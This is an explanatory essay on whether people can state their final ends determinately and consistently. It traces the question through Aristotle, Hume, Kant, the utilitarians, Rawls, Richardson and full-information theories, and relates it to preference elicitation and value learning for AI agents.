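# Whether people can state their final ends, and what this means for learning values

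## What does it mean to state a final end?

A final end is something a person wants for its own sake, and not only as a means to something else. Money is the usual example of an instrumental end, because people want it mainly for what it buys. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about which ends are final. People who have to name one readily name happiness, but they may not be able to say what they mean by it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that nobody can say definitely and consistently what they want when they want to be happy, and psychologists and economists have since asked people related questions in surveys and experiments. The dispute now also matters in practice to engineers who build machines to act on people's behalf, because such a machine needs some account of what the person wants.

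### Where the question "why?" stops

In *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals* (1751), David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. He might also have said that he needs his health to do his work, that he works for money, and that money is the instrument of pleasure, but he could give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume thought that every such chain has to end, since one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another. Aristotle had made the same point some two thousand years earlier in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, arguing that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be "empty and vain".

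The argument shows that each chain stops somewhere, but not that all chains stop at the same place. Hume's man stops at two, avoiding pain and getting pleasure. Aristotle needed a further observation to single out happiness. People choose honour, pleasure and virtue partly for themselves (they would want them even if nothing came of them) and partly because they expect these things to make them happy. So an end can be both final and instrumental, but happiness is the one end that people never want for the sake of anything else.

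The answers at the end of a chain of "why?" questions carry the least information. Aristotle conceded that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude" until someone gives a clearer account of it. His own account was a life of activity in accordance with virtue. Asking "why?" again cannot produce such an account, because the question leads only from means to what the means are for. Someone who says that her exercise, her career and her marriage all make her happy has given the same reason for each, and that reason doesn't help her when the career and the marriage conflict. For that, she would have to work back from happiness and say what would count as being happy.

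### Determinate and consistent ends

An end is determinate if it is definite enough to settle which outcomes fulfil it and how well. If a person's end is to run a marathon in under four hours, a stopwatch can show whether she has achieved it. Most choices also depend on how well each option would fulfil the end, since options seldom divide neatly into those that would make a person happy and those that would not. Determinacy comes in degrees, and Aristotle advised asking only for as much precision as the subject allows. A person who cannot define happiness in general may still have an end definite enough for the decision she faces.

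Consistency is a separate requirement that a person's ends and rankings fit together. Cyclic preferences are one way to violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the case of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, which leaves her with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying regardless of the trades she has already made, which critics dispute. Even without the dealer, she cannot use her ranking to choose a stamp when all three are available.

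The other failure is to contradict oneself between occasions, as when a person ranks A above B on Monday and B above A on Tuesday, though neither her information nor her outlook has changed. Not every reversal is a contradiction. The encyclopedia describes a dinner guest who declines an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket but takes it when there is also an orange. Her choices are consistent because she would be rude only if she took the last piece.

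People can state a final end consistently without stating it determinately. A man who answers "happiness" every time he is asked for forty years is consistent, but his answer may not tell anyone what he is aiming at.

### Two jobs

Suppose a woman with two job offers says she wants to be happy. On scales from 0 to 10, job A scores 8 for pay and 3 for the company of friends, while job B scores 4 for pay and 8 for company. Even if these scores are right and nothing else about the jobs matters to her, we still can't tell from what she said how to weigh pay against company.

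Let *w* be the weight of pay in her happiness, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let 1 − *w* be the weight of company. Then the jobs come out as follows:

- Job A: 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*
- Job B: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

Job A is better for her if 3 + 5*w* is greater than 8 − 4*w*, which means *w* must be above 5/9, or about 0.56. At equal weights, A scores 5.5 and B scores 6. With a weight of 0.7 for pay, A scores 6.5 and B scores 5.2. The statement "I want to be happy" is consistent with either result, so it doesn't determine which job is better for her.

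Adding up weighted scores assumes that the value of pay to her does not depend on how much company she has. This would be false if she enjoyed money only when she had friends to spend it with. The simple formula is still enough to show what is missing from her statement.

### Ignorance, inarticulacy, indeterminacy

If someone asks her for *w*, she will probably say that she doesn't know. That answer is compatible with three quite different conditions.

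She may not know her own end. In that case, pay and company matter to her in some definite proportion, but she has never worked among strangers and doesn't know how much she would mind. She could learn this from a trial month in job A, from people who have taken such jobs, or from thinking harder about her past. The aim would be to find out her idealised preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and more reflective. Asking her the same question in more careful words would not help, because she would still be guessing.

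Or she may be inarticulate. She knows which life she wants and would recognise it in a concrete description, but she cannot express it as a number or a sentence. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives a mild everyday example, in which a traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but never mentioned. The remedy is better elicitation, not more facts about airports. Elicitation is any procedure for drawing out an answer about what someone wants, such as a survey, a rating, a comparison or an interview.

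The third possibility is that her end is indeterminate, so she has no definite weight to discover or express. Perhaps any value from 0.4 to 0.7 would describe what she wants equally well. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that this is the normal case. In his view, reasons "do not come with previously assigned weights", and a person assigns them in deciding. Neither information nor skilful questioning can then uncover the answer. She can make her end more definite by saying what would count as achieving it, which philosophers call specification, or she can act on incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked. An indeterminate end does not always prevent a decision. If her range ran from 0.6 to 0.8, job A would be the better choice at every weight in it.

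Mistaking the third condition for one of the others is especially harmful, because a persistent questioner will usually get a number and assume it reflects a value the person already held. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, criticized surveys that ask people what a wetland or clean air is worth to them in dollars for this reason. They believed that people hold strong values about such things but not in monetary form, so the survey creates the figure it is meant to measure. They argued that survey designers should therefore act less like archaeologists, who uncover what is already there, and more like architects, who help to build something defensible. The respondent's answer expresses a constructed preference, which she forms while answering rather than retrieving it from memory.

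The encyclopedia sorts gaps in a person's ranking along similar lines. A gap reflects ignorance if it has exactly one resolution, which knowledge or reflection would reveal. It reflects indeterminacy if it has several possible resolutions, or if it has none because the person cannot compare the options, as when someone has to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. The scheme does not cover inarticulacy, because an inarticulate person may have a complete ranking but be unable to report all of it.

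It is hard to tell the conditions apart in practice. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent and questioned them about ten features, such as neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for a technical explanation, and every one of them asked for help at least once. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation, so a plain question is often the wrong way to elicit a preference. But the researchers counted any non-empty answer as a success, so their results don't distinguish people who made up a preference on the spot from people who had finally found the words for one. Their formal model does not separate the two either. It describes users as constructing preferences, yet it assumes that each user has a definite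 target item from the start, so it cannot represent a user whose preferences are really indeterminate.

*ACCORD* (2026), a test of AI shopping and travel assistants, distinguishes preferences that a user holds but has not mentioned, such as a shoe size, from those that form only when the assistant brings something up. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates might learn that a shoe has one and then want it. Asking her directly before the conversation could reveal her shoe size but not a wish for the plate, because she did not yet have that wish.

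### Words, choices and what lies between

A stated preference is what a person says she wants. A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from her choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not adopt this definition, but many still infer rankings from behaviour. Under the simplest rule, an observer infers that a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she picked X when Y was also available.

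If the woman takes job A, and the weighted sum is the right model of her, an observer learns only that *w* is at least 5/9. A statement could in principle give the exact figure, as Ellis and Huang point out, but only if she has one and can express it.

Economists summarise a ranking with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. In the basic version, only the order of the numbers matters. Scores of 6.5 for job A and 5.2 for job B describe the same preference as scores of 100 and 1. A ranking has a utility function of this kind only if it covers every pair of outcomes and contains no cycles.

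A reward function is also a numerical objective, but it belongs to a machine. Designers give it to a learning system, or the system tries to infer it. *ACCORD*, for example, scores a purchase from 0 to 1 on each of the shopper's preferences, with part marks where the shopper is flexible, and averages the scores if the purchase meets the basic goal. An unweighted average would favour job B for the woman, by 6 to 5.5, though nothing she said implies that pay and company count equally. Value learning aims to do better by inferring what a person wants from her words, choices or other behaviour so that a machine can act on it.

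Much of the evidence used to learn people's values is hard to class as either a statement or a choice. Developers of AI systems show people two answers from a model and ask which is better, or ask for a score, and then train the model towards the kind of answer that people favour. The textbook section *Preferences*, in the AI Safety Book, treats such rankings as a use of stated preferences, while *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) introduces the same methods under revealed preferences.

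The usual contrast between stated and revealed preferences combines two distinctions. One is whether a person describes what she wants or picks an option, and the other is whether she faces the consequences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a study of what AI models themselves prefer, counts a preference as merely stated when the chooser does not face the consequences, so it makes the models carry out the tasks they select. But descriptions can have consequences too. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment wrote instructions for an AI agent that then chose between lotteries for them, possibly for real money, and those instructions still count as stated preferences.

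Suppose the woman compares two pieces of AI-written career advice, one recommending job A and the other job B. Like a chooser, she picks between concrete options and need not define happiness or state a weight. But picking does not get her either job, and she may simply prefer the tone of one answer. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers can read an answer to such a question either as a report on the person's own mind or as another piece of behaviour. A score out of ten is closer to a report, since she has to translate her opinion into a scale, while a comparison is closer to behaviour. The comparison becomes a full choice only if she then follows the advice she picked.

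## Why did Kant think no one can say what happiness is for them?

The woman with two job offers couldn't get from "I want to be happy" to a choice, because she hadn't said how much pay or company mattered to her. Kant thought everyone is in this position about their life as a whole. He argued for this in a few pages of the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a book about the basis of morality in which happiness is a side issue. He asked there whether reason can command people to do anything for the sake of their own happiness, and concluded that it can only advise them.

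### An end that everyone has

Kant began with the rule that a rational person who wills an end also wills any means to it that are indispensable and within her control. For example, someone who fully intends to bisect a line, and knows that the only precise way is to draw two arcs from its endpoints, also intends to draw the arcs. Kant called instructions for achieving such ends imperatives of skill. They apply only to people who have the end, whether or not that end is good. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing him have equal worth as imperatives of skill.

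Nobody has to want to bisect a line, but Kant thought that all human beings want to be happy by natural necessity. So one might expect the rules of prudence, by which he meant skill in choosing the means to one's own greatest well-being, to bind everybody. Kant agreed that they would work just like rules of skill if people could form a definite concept of happiness. He argued that they can't:

1. Everyone wants to be happy.
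2. People can learn only from experience what would contribute to their happiness.
3. The idea of happiness demands an absolute whole, namely a maximum of well-being in a person's present condition and in every future one.
4. No finite being, however perceptive and powerful, can form a determinate concept of that whole.
5. So nobody can say "determinately and in a way that is harmonious with himself" what he really wants.

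The second step rules out deriving the answer from the concept alone. Thinking about the word "happiness" will not tell a person whether she would enjoy living abroad. The argument depends mostly on the third step. Experience is a fairly good guide to what makes an evening pleasant, but to know what would make her whole life as happy as possible, she would have to compare it with all the lives she will never try.

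People who want to be happy may not want the greatest possible happiness. Kant sometimes used a less demanding idea. David Forman's *Kant's Moderate Cynicism and the Harmony between Virtue and Worldly Happiness* cites a passage where Kant describes happiness as the satisfaction of our inclinations once we have brought them into a merely "tolerable system". A person who would settle for that need not know whether some other life would have been better. But she does need to know whether the life she picks will stay tolerable, and Kant's examples cast doubt on whether she can know that either.

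### Wealth, insight, long life and health

Kant considered four things that a person might ask for to be happy. Wealth could bring her worry, envy and harassment. Knowledge and insight could reveal unavoidable evils that she would otherwise not have noticed, or burden her with new needs. A long life might turn out to be a long misery. Even health might not make her happy, because physical discomfort has often kept people from excesses that perfect health would have allowed.

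Most of these are failures of prediction. The person gets what she asked for, and its consequences make her unhappy. The remark about new needs is different, because there the pursuit of happiness changes what she wants. Forman finds a longer version of this thought in Kant's essay *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* (1786), which owes much to Rousseau. In it, early human beings use reason to compare unfamiliar fruit with the food instinct led them to, and go on to acquire desires for luxuries nobody had needed. Suppose that education would give a woman ten strong desires, of which she could satisfy seven, while without it she would have three desires and satisfy them all. Even if she foresaw both lives perfectly, she would still need a way to tell which contained more well-being, and "a maximum of well-being" doesn't supply one.

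Kant's examples show only that wealth or health might make someone miserable, not that they usually do, but that possibility is enough for his argument. A command of reason has to present an action as necessary, and no action is necessary for happiness if it might produce the opposite. That leaves only counsels, such as to practise diet, frugality, politeness and restraint, which experience teaches "most promote welfare on the average". A spendthrift who ignores this advice and is happy anyway has made no mistake in reasoning.

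Forman goes further and concludes that reason does not counsel people to seek wealth, insight, health or long life. He observes that the habits on Kant's list require few assumptions about how the world will treat a person, since they mostly change her own attitude. But Kant gave no evidence for the list, as Forman acknowledges, and the four examples cannot justify it. Frugality can also go wrong, for instance if someone saves for a retirement she doesn't live to see. Which goals do best on average is an empirical question, which researchers now study with surveys of happiness.

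Kant later gave another argument that prudence can't command. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he imagined that everyone agreed completely about what pleases them and how to get it. Even then, he argued, the agreement would be a contingent fact about human feelings, so it could not ground a law. His view of prudence therefore doesn't depend on his claim that people cannot say what happiness is for them, and someone could accept either without the other.

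### Is the end unknown or indefinite?

The argument in the *Groundwork* has two readings, one about ignorance and one about indeterminacy. On the first reading, some life really would give a person the greatest well-being, but she can't know which. On the second, the concept of happiness doesn't pick out any such life, so there is nothing for her to know. Inarticulacy plays no part in the argument, because Kant never suggests that people know what would make them happy but lack the words for it.

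Several of Kant's phrases suggest that people can't say what happiness is for them because they don't know what would make them happy. He wrote that a person can't determine with complete certainty "what will make him truly happy, because omniscience would be required for that". This suggests that something would make him truly happy and that an omniscient being could name it. Kant also wrote that the rules of prudence would be just like rules of skill if one could specify the means to happiness with certainty, which suggests that the only difficulty is finding the means. Forman largely follows this reading. He denies that Kant had indecision or poor introspection in mind, and thinks a person would have to know which of her inclinations to satisfy, and in which order, to reach maximum well-being.

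Other phrases favour indeterminacy. Kant called the concept of happiness itself indeterminate, and he thought people can't state "what they wish and will", which is an end and not a means. He also called happiness an ideal of imagination, not of reason. For Kant, an idea of reason is a conception of a whole that comes before its parts and assigns each of them a place. According to lecture notes that Forman quotes, Kant told his students that with happiness "we have no concept of the whole" and only put it together out of parts. Similarly, someone doing a jigsaw without the picture can't be sure that the pieces in the box come from a single puzzle. Forman concedes a similar point, that there is no reason to think the elements of happiness even could form a coherent whole.

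The remark about omniscience is less decisive than it looks, because Kant said that omniscience is required, not that it would be enough. Suppose the woman with two job offers could foresee every consequence of both jobs for the rest of her life. Her foresight would confirm her scores for pay and company, but she could learn from it how to weigh pay against company only if she already had a definite weight for each.

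Kant's other accounts of happiness don't settle the matter, because they conflict on this point. The *Critique of Practical Reason* defines happiness as a rational being's consciousness of an agreeableness of life that accompanies his whole existence without interruption. This sounds definite, and Kant insisted in the same chapter that pleasure is of one kind whatever its source. He described a man who returns a rare book unread to avoid missing a hunt, and who leaves in the middle of a fine speech to be on time for dinner. Kant thought the man can compare such different things because he cares only how great the pleasure is, how long it lasts, how easily he can get it and how often he can repeat it. Similarly, someone who wants money to spend doesn't care where the gold came from. If people compare pleasures this way, the two jobs differ only in how much pleasure they would bring, and the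 woman's problem is to forecast that amount.

Yet a few pages later Kant called happiness only a general name for whatever moves people to act, and the name doesn't specify what that is. He wrote that what a person counts as happiness depends on her own feelings of pleasure and pain, and changes as her needs change. Forman also cites a lecture in which Kant said that we can't conceive of unbroken happiness, because our concepts of happiness depend on an alternation of well-being and pain. If so, the definition of happiness as uninterrupted agreeableness describes a state that no one can conceive of.

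The best evidence for indeterminacy is in Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant imagined a person whose will controlled the whole of nature. He argued that even then no fixed law of nature could match this person's "vacillating concept" of happiness, because people imagine happiness in such different ways and change their idea of it so often. Complete power would solve the problem of finding means, but the person might still not know what she would enjoy. An idea of happiness that keeps changing is inconsistent, but it may be definite at any given moment. Kant went further when he added that each person sets this purpose before himself "arbitrarily". If people set this end rather than discover it, there was no fact about it for them to know beforehand.

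Taken alone, the argument of the *Groundwork* better supports the claim that people are ignorant of their end than the claim that the end is indeterminate, since most of its examples concern unforeseen consequences. To show indeterminacy, Kant also needs the premise that nothing would settle how a person's possible lives rank, even if she could see them in full. He came close to stating this premise in his lectures and in the *Critique of Judgement*, but he didn't reconcile it with his claim that people compare all pleasures by their amount. A person may also be unable to foresee her possible lives and still have no ranking of them if someone showed them to her.

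Interpreters have looked in Kant for something that could supply the missing order. *Reason and the Idea of the Highest Good* (Dyck and Allore, 2024) traces the ideal of happiness to practical reason, which seeks something unconditioned behind every condition and arrives at both virtue and happiness. This would explain why people demand complete happiness although experience gives them only pieces of it. Gary Watson's *Kant on Happiness in the Moral Life* (1983) argues that people can unite their ends into a system only from the moral point of view, and that prudence by itself gives no definite principle. Forman considers this reading somewhat speculative. Even if it is right, it gives the woman little help, because morality would permit her to take either job.

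### Aristotle on a shared name

Long before Kant, Aristotle observed in Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that nearly everyone, educated or not, calls the highest good happiness and equates it with living well, but that people disagree about what happiness is. Most people name something obvious, such as pleasure, wealth or honour, while the wise give a different account. The same person often changes his answer, naming health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor.

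This man fails as Kant described, because his answers don't agree with each other. But Aristotle's explanation is more hopeful. The man names whatever he lacks at the time, so his answers are better evidence of his circumstances than of his end. Aristotle thought the dispute had a correct answer, which was his own account of happiness as virtuous activity, and that philosophical inquiry could find it. But he was asking what the good is for human beings in general, so someone who accepts his account still has to decide which virtuous activities to spend her life on, and there she faces Kant's difficulty again.

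### Could happiness simply be pleasure?

The British utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick defended one of the popular answers on Aristotle's list, pleasure. Mill defined happiness in *Utilitarianism* (1861) as pleasure and the absence of pain. If he was right, a person who says she wants to be happy has stated a definite end, the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. Her end is definite even if she doesn't know which job would achieve it, just as a traveller can want the shortest route to Rome before she has seen a map.

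Hedonists can accept everything in Kant's four examples. On their view, wealth that brings worry and envy is a poor choice because it produces more pain than the person expected. Bentham proposed measuring a pleasure by its intensity and duration, how certain and how near it is, and whether it tends to lead to further pleasures or to pains. This calculation already includes uncertainty about consequences, so such uncertainty can't be an objection to it. The passage about the hunt and the dinner suggests that Kant agreed with Bentham about how people compare pleasures. Hedonists can therefore agree with Kant that people don't know what will make them happy, while rejecting his claim that their end is indeterminate.

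Mill made the reply harder to defend by holding that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He thought that if people who know two pleasures well prefer one even when it comes with more discontent, that one is better. This may be more plausible than Bentham's view, but it means a person cannot choose between lives just by adding up amounts of pleasure.

### Rawls on looking for a single end

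In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) gave the fullest answer to the hedonists in terms of choice. He was less interested in whether pleasure is the only good than in why anyone would want it to be. People have many aims and no ready standard for comparing them when they conflict. A dominant end, to which all the others are subordinate, would solve this problem because every decision would then be about how to achieve that end. Rawls said its defenders want a procedure that a person can follow herself, that applies to choices generally, and that is sure to lead to the best result, at least when she is well informed and able to calculate.

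On Rawls's account, happiness can't be the end a person uses to choose between plans of life. He held that a person is happy when a rational plan of life is going well and she has good reason to expect that it will continue to do so. Happiness in this sense is an inclusive end, because the plan contains many aims and puts them in order. A person would need to have chosen a plan already before she could use happiness to choose between two.

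Concrete goals such as power or wealth would give a procedure for choosing, but only a fanatic would sacrifice everything else to them. Rawls's example of a consistent dominant end comes from Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, who held that we should prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one only so far as it serves God. Rawls thought such an end seems moderate only while it is vague, because believers who don't know exactly what God intends have to balance competing considerations like everyone else. In Rawls's reconstruction, the hedonist arrives at pleasure by elimination, as the only end that is definite without requiring a particular way of life.

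One of Rawls's two main objections is that people can measure pleasure only if it is a specific quality of feeling, and then it is no longer plausible as the only rational aim. Wanting one kind of sensation above everything else seemed to him as unbalanced as wanting power above everything else. Sidgwick was reluctant to treat pleasure as a specific quality and defined it as feeling that a person apprehends as desirable or, in a comparison, preferable. But he also wanted to use pleasure to weigh knowledge, beauty and friendship against each other, and Rawls argued that this required the specific quality Sidgwick had rejected.

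The other objection is that pleasure has several dimensions, so the original problem comes back. Suppose one evening would give a person three hours of pleasure at intensity 8, and another would give her seven hours at intensity 4. If she multiplies intensity by duration, the evenings score 24 and 28, and the longer one is better. If she gives intense pleasures more weight by squaring the intensity first, they score 192 and 112, and the shorter one is better. A hedonist could answer that "intensity 8" just means a feeling worth twice as much per hour as "intensity 4", which makes multiplication correct by definition. But someone would still have to find out whether the feeling is worth twice as much, and the natural way is to ask how many hours of the milder pleasure she would give up for an hour of the stronger. The numbers would then depend on her preference, so she could not use them to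 work out what to prefer.

Pain raises the same difficulty. Petrarch wrote that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain. Rawls pointed out that this comparison uses a standard more basic than either, which the person has to supply herself.

The first of these objections will persuade only readers who share Rawls's sense of what is inhuman. A convinced hedonist can reply that people find pleasure in friendship, work and helping others, so living for pleasure need not resemble living for power. The objection about dimensions is stronger, because it applies even if pleasure is the only thing that matters. It shows that the hedonist reply to Kant is incomplete. "As much pleasure as possible" is a definite end only for someone who has definite rates at which she would trade intensity for duration, or pleasure for pain, and a person can want pleasure without having such rates. The objection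 doesn't prove that people's ends are indeterminate, since a particular person may have these rates. Nor does it refute hedonism as a theory of what is good, since the best life might be the one with the most pleasure even if nobody could use that fact to make a decision.

Rawls also considered whether economists' utility functions had already solved the problem. He answered that they presuppose a complete ranking and don't explain how a person arrives at it. If the woman already prefers one of the jobs, an economist can give it the higher number, but she can't use that number to decide.

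## Would careful reflection settle what a person's end is?

The woman with two job offers still has to decide how much pay matters to her compared with company. On one influential view, reasoning can't help her decide, because it only finds means to ends that a person already has. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz, 2008) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1954 claim that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". Philosophers often call this view Humean, after Hume's observation that a man who exercises for his health can give no reason for hating pain. Decision theorists mostly accept it as a working assumption. They can advise a missionary and a sadist equally well, because their theory doesn't distinguish between their clients' goals.

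If this view is right, the woman can reason about what each job would be like, but not about how much weight to give the differences between them when she decides.

### Working out what would count

Aristotle appears to have held a similar view. He wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends and not about the ends themselves, as a doctor considers how to cure a patient but not whether to. Aurel Kolnai argued the reverse in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He thought that someone with one fixed end and several ways to reach it has a technical problem, which an expert could solve for her. In his view, deliberation proper starts when ends compete, for instance because the best means to one would damage another, and she has to decide which end to pursue and how far.

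Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found room for reasoning about ends within Aristotle's own theory. A thing can contribute to an end by causing it, as a drug causes relief from pain, or by being part of it, as a walk along the coast can be part of an interesting holiday. Someone who wants a good life, a satisfying profession or an amusing evening, to use Wiggins's examples, starts with a very vague description of what she wants and has to work out what would satisfy it before she can look for means. If the means turn out to require her to give up too much, she may have to go back and find a better description. Wiggins took Aristotle to regard this as an intellectual problem, which people can solve well or badly.

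Cammack rejects this reading in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, arguing that Aristotle meant his denial literally. On her account, he allowed that people can reflect on what their ends consist in, but he didn't count this as deliberation, because he thought that people deliberate only about what is in their power and that their ends come from nature. If nature had fixed the woman's end, she could only discover it. Wiggins's vague descriptions leave open whether she has a definite end to discover.

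### Richardson's test of fit

The American philosopher Henry Richardson turned this idea into a theory. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, presents specification as an alternative both to deducing actions from rules and to looking for means. In an earlier article, *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems* (1990), he had defined it as a relation between two norms, and the definition also covers ends. One norm, *p*, specifies another, *q*, if it meets four conditions:

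1. *p* has the same status as *q*, so a specification of an end is itself an end.
2. Anything that would satisfy *p* would also satisfy *q*, if we read both as holding without exception.
3. *p* adds substance to *q* by saying, for example, what, where, when, how, by what means or with whom.
4. Nothing that *p* adds is irrelevant to *q*.

The second condition separates specifications from means. Buying a plane ticket may be a means to an interesting holiday, but someone can buy the ticket and have no holiday. In applying the condition, we treat the norms as exceptionless only to compare them. Richardson thought that the ends people start with usually allow exceptions, which is why people can qualify an end without giving it up.

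Suppose the woman specifies "I want to be happy" as "I want to spend most evenings with friends and never worry about the rent". This is still an end, it says more than the original, and everything it adds bears on her happiness. It meets the second condition if a life like that really would be a happy one, which she may be wrong about. Now suppose both salaries would comfortably cover the rent. The extra money in job A no longer counts for anything, so both jobs should get the same score for pay, say 10. With *w* as the weight of pay, they now come out as follows:

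- Job A: 10*w* + 3(1 − *w*)
- Job B: 10*w* + 8(1 − *w*)

Job B is ahead by 5(1 − *w*), which is positive at every weight below 1. She has decided without finding the weight, because she changed what the pay score measures.

Other specifications would have favoured job A, so she needs a way to choose a specification. Richardson's test is how well it fits with the rest of the person's ends. Suppose the woman also wants to put her younger brother through university, and the salary in job B wouldn't cover his fees. She could take job A for three years and put off the evenings with friends. Or she could specify the other end more narrowly, by letting him borrow the fees and helping him in other ways. To choose, she asks why she wants to help him. If she wants to help him so that they stay close, and he lives near job B, a loan and a weekly dinner would achieve that better than money sent from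 another city. Her reason for one end supports a particular specification of another. In a later chapter of the same book, *Practical coherence* (1994), Richardson argues that a step which doesn't follow deductively from one norm can get support from others in this way.

### Choosing an end in order to have one

This test assumes that a person already has plenty of other ends. Schmidtz considers someone who doesn't, a teenager named Kate who wants a career but has no idea what she wants to do with her life. She decides to become a surgeon. Schmidtz calls her earlier goal of having a career a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves such an end by acquiring other ends. Years later Kate may practise surgery for its own sake, and it is then a final end that she chose for a reason.

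Schmidtz argues that surgery isn't merely a means to having a career for Kate, because her reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it. If she had become a surgeon for prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have lost her reason to continue. But her teenage goal was to find a career, and surgery didn't become pointless once she achieved that goal by settling on it. Similarly, Schmidtz's love of writing helped him get a university job, but he doesn't expect to stop wanting to write when he retires.

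This is a good but limited answer to Russell. Law or carpentry might also have given Kate a career, so her maieutic end explains why it was rational to settle on something but not why it had to be surgery. Schmidtz thinks that ends people have without choosing them, such as survival and being good at what they do, help them judge which other ends to adopt. He accepts a version of Harry Frankfurt's point that a person who cared about nothing couldn't begin to ask how to live. But he compares these unchosen ends to a launching pad, which the rocket leaves behind. A person who starts by merely wanting to survive looks for something to live for, and afterwards wants to survive partly for the sake of what she found.

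At sixteen, Kate did not yet have a particular career as an end, so a researcher could not have discovered one by asking her better questions. Any career she named would have been a guess or an invention.

### Does she find the specification or make it?

Richardson anticipated the complaint that he had won a "purely verbal victory". According to this complaint, people may narrow down their ends by thinking, but that doesn't make the narrowing rational. The woman could have specified happiness as a quiet life, an adventurous one or a rich one. If nothing makes one of these better than the others, she has just picked an end, even if the process is called reasoning.

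His reply is the test of fit, by which a specification isn't arbitrary if the person can support it from her other ends. She can revise those ends too if they cause trouble. Richardson's *Ultimate ends* (1994) extends this test to a person's highest end, using long fictional examples. He acknowledges that the examples may look circular, because their characters start out with roughly Aristotelian or liberal commitments. Some circularity is unavoidable if people can judge ends only by other ends. But two different sets of ends may each fit together well. The woman may have a coherent life whether she takes job B and eats with her brother every week or takes job A and pays his fees.

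Another problem is that a small change in circumstances can radically change which set of ends is the most coherent, as *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a Vanderbilt University dissertation, points out. If rents rise or a friend moves away, the woman may find that a different plan fits best, and she could spend her life switching plans. The dissertation concludes that a theory of coherence needs some element of stability over time. But stability favours whichever specification she happened to adopt first.

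Elijah Millgram, who reviewed Richardson's book in *Mind* in 1996, has raised the more basic question of what makes one specification correct and another mistaken on views of this kind. Calling the better one more coherent doesn't help much without an independent account of coherence. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argued that people learn what matters to them from experience, and that pleasure and displeasure are part of the evidence. The woman's plan might fit all her other ends, yet she might still be bored after a month of evenings with friends. Comparing the plan with her existing ends would not have revealed this.

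Millgram's point is a good reason not to rely on fit alone, but experience has limits too. Boredom can show her that a specification is wrong, but not which of the remaining ones is right. Also, probably no one could finish specifying an end. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends a similar claim about moral principles, that nobody can fully set out how moral properties depend on the other properties of a situation. Personal ends seem no easier to specify fully. For example, "most evenings with friends" doesn't settle whether a video call counts.

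Richardson's later work suggests that he accepts that people make some of their norms. Cruft (2023), in *Moral powers and the moral community*, describes Richardson's view that a moral community can create new norms and so settle what was previously indeterminate. Two people first work out how to respect a right whose content is unclear, and the whole community then ratifies their solution. This view is about morality, but something like it is plausible for a person's own ends. Her other ends and her experience rule out many specifications of an end, and she decides between those that are left. She can then state her end sincerely and accurately, although the same statement would have been false before she decided.

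### What would she want if she knew everything?

Another tradition tries to avoid this result by asking what a person would want under ideal conditions. These idealised preferences are supposed to exist whether or not she ever works them out. Richard Brandt developed one such account in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind all the relevant information available in her time, without anyone telling her what is good. For example, a woman who grew up poor may crave far more money than she can use. If this craving would fade once she fully took in that she is no longer at risk of poverty, it isn't rational.

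In Peter Railton's version, from *Moral Realism* (1986), what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want, rather than what the informed version would want for herself. Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The difference matters because a fully informed person has no use for a map or a doctor's advice, but her actual self may need both.

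In cases like Lonnie's, the information only corrects a mistake about means, since he wanted to feel better all along. But the informed self of the woman with two job offers would have to know what each life is like and then say which is better for her. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argued that no one could be in a position to do this.

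One difficulty is that knowing some lives keeps a person from experiencing others. Sobel's example is an Amish person who has never known what other lives her society offers. Her ignorance is part of what her life is like, so an adviser who has sampled many lives can't experience it as she does. The adviser could live each life in turn and forget it before starting the next, but at the end she would have to recover the memories and compare them. Her personality at that point would affect which lives she could appreciate. For example, a solitary person may remember a crowded house quite differently from a sociable one.

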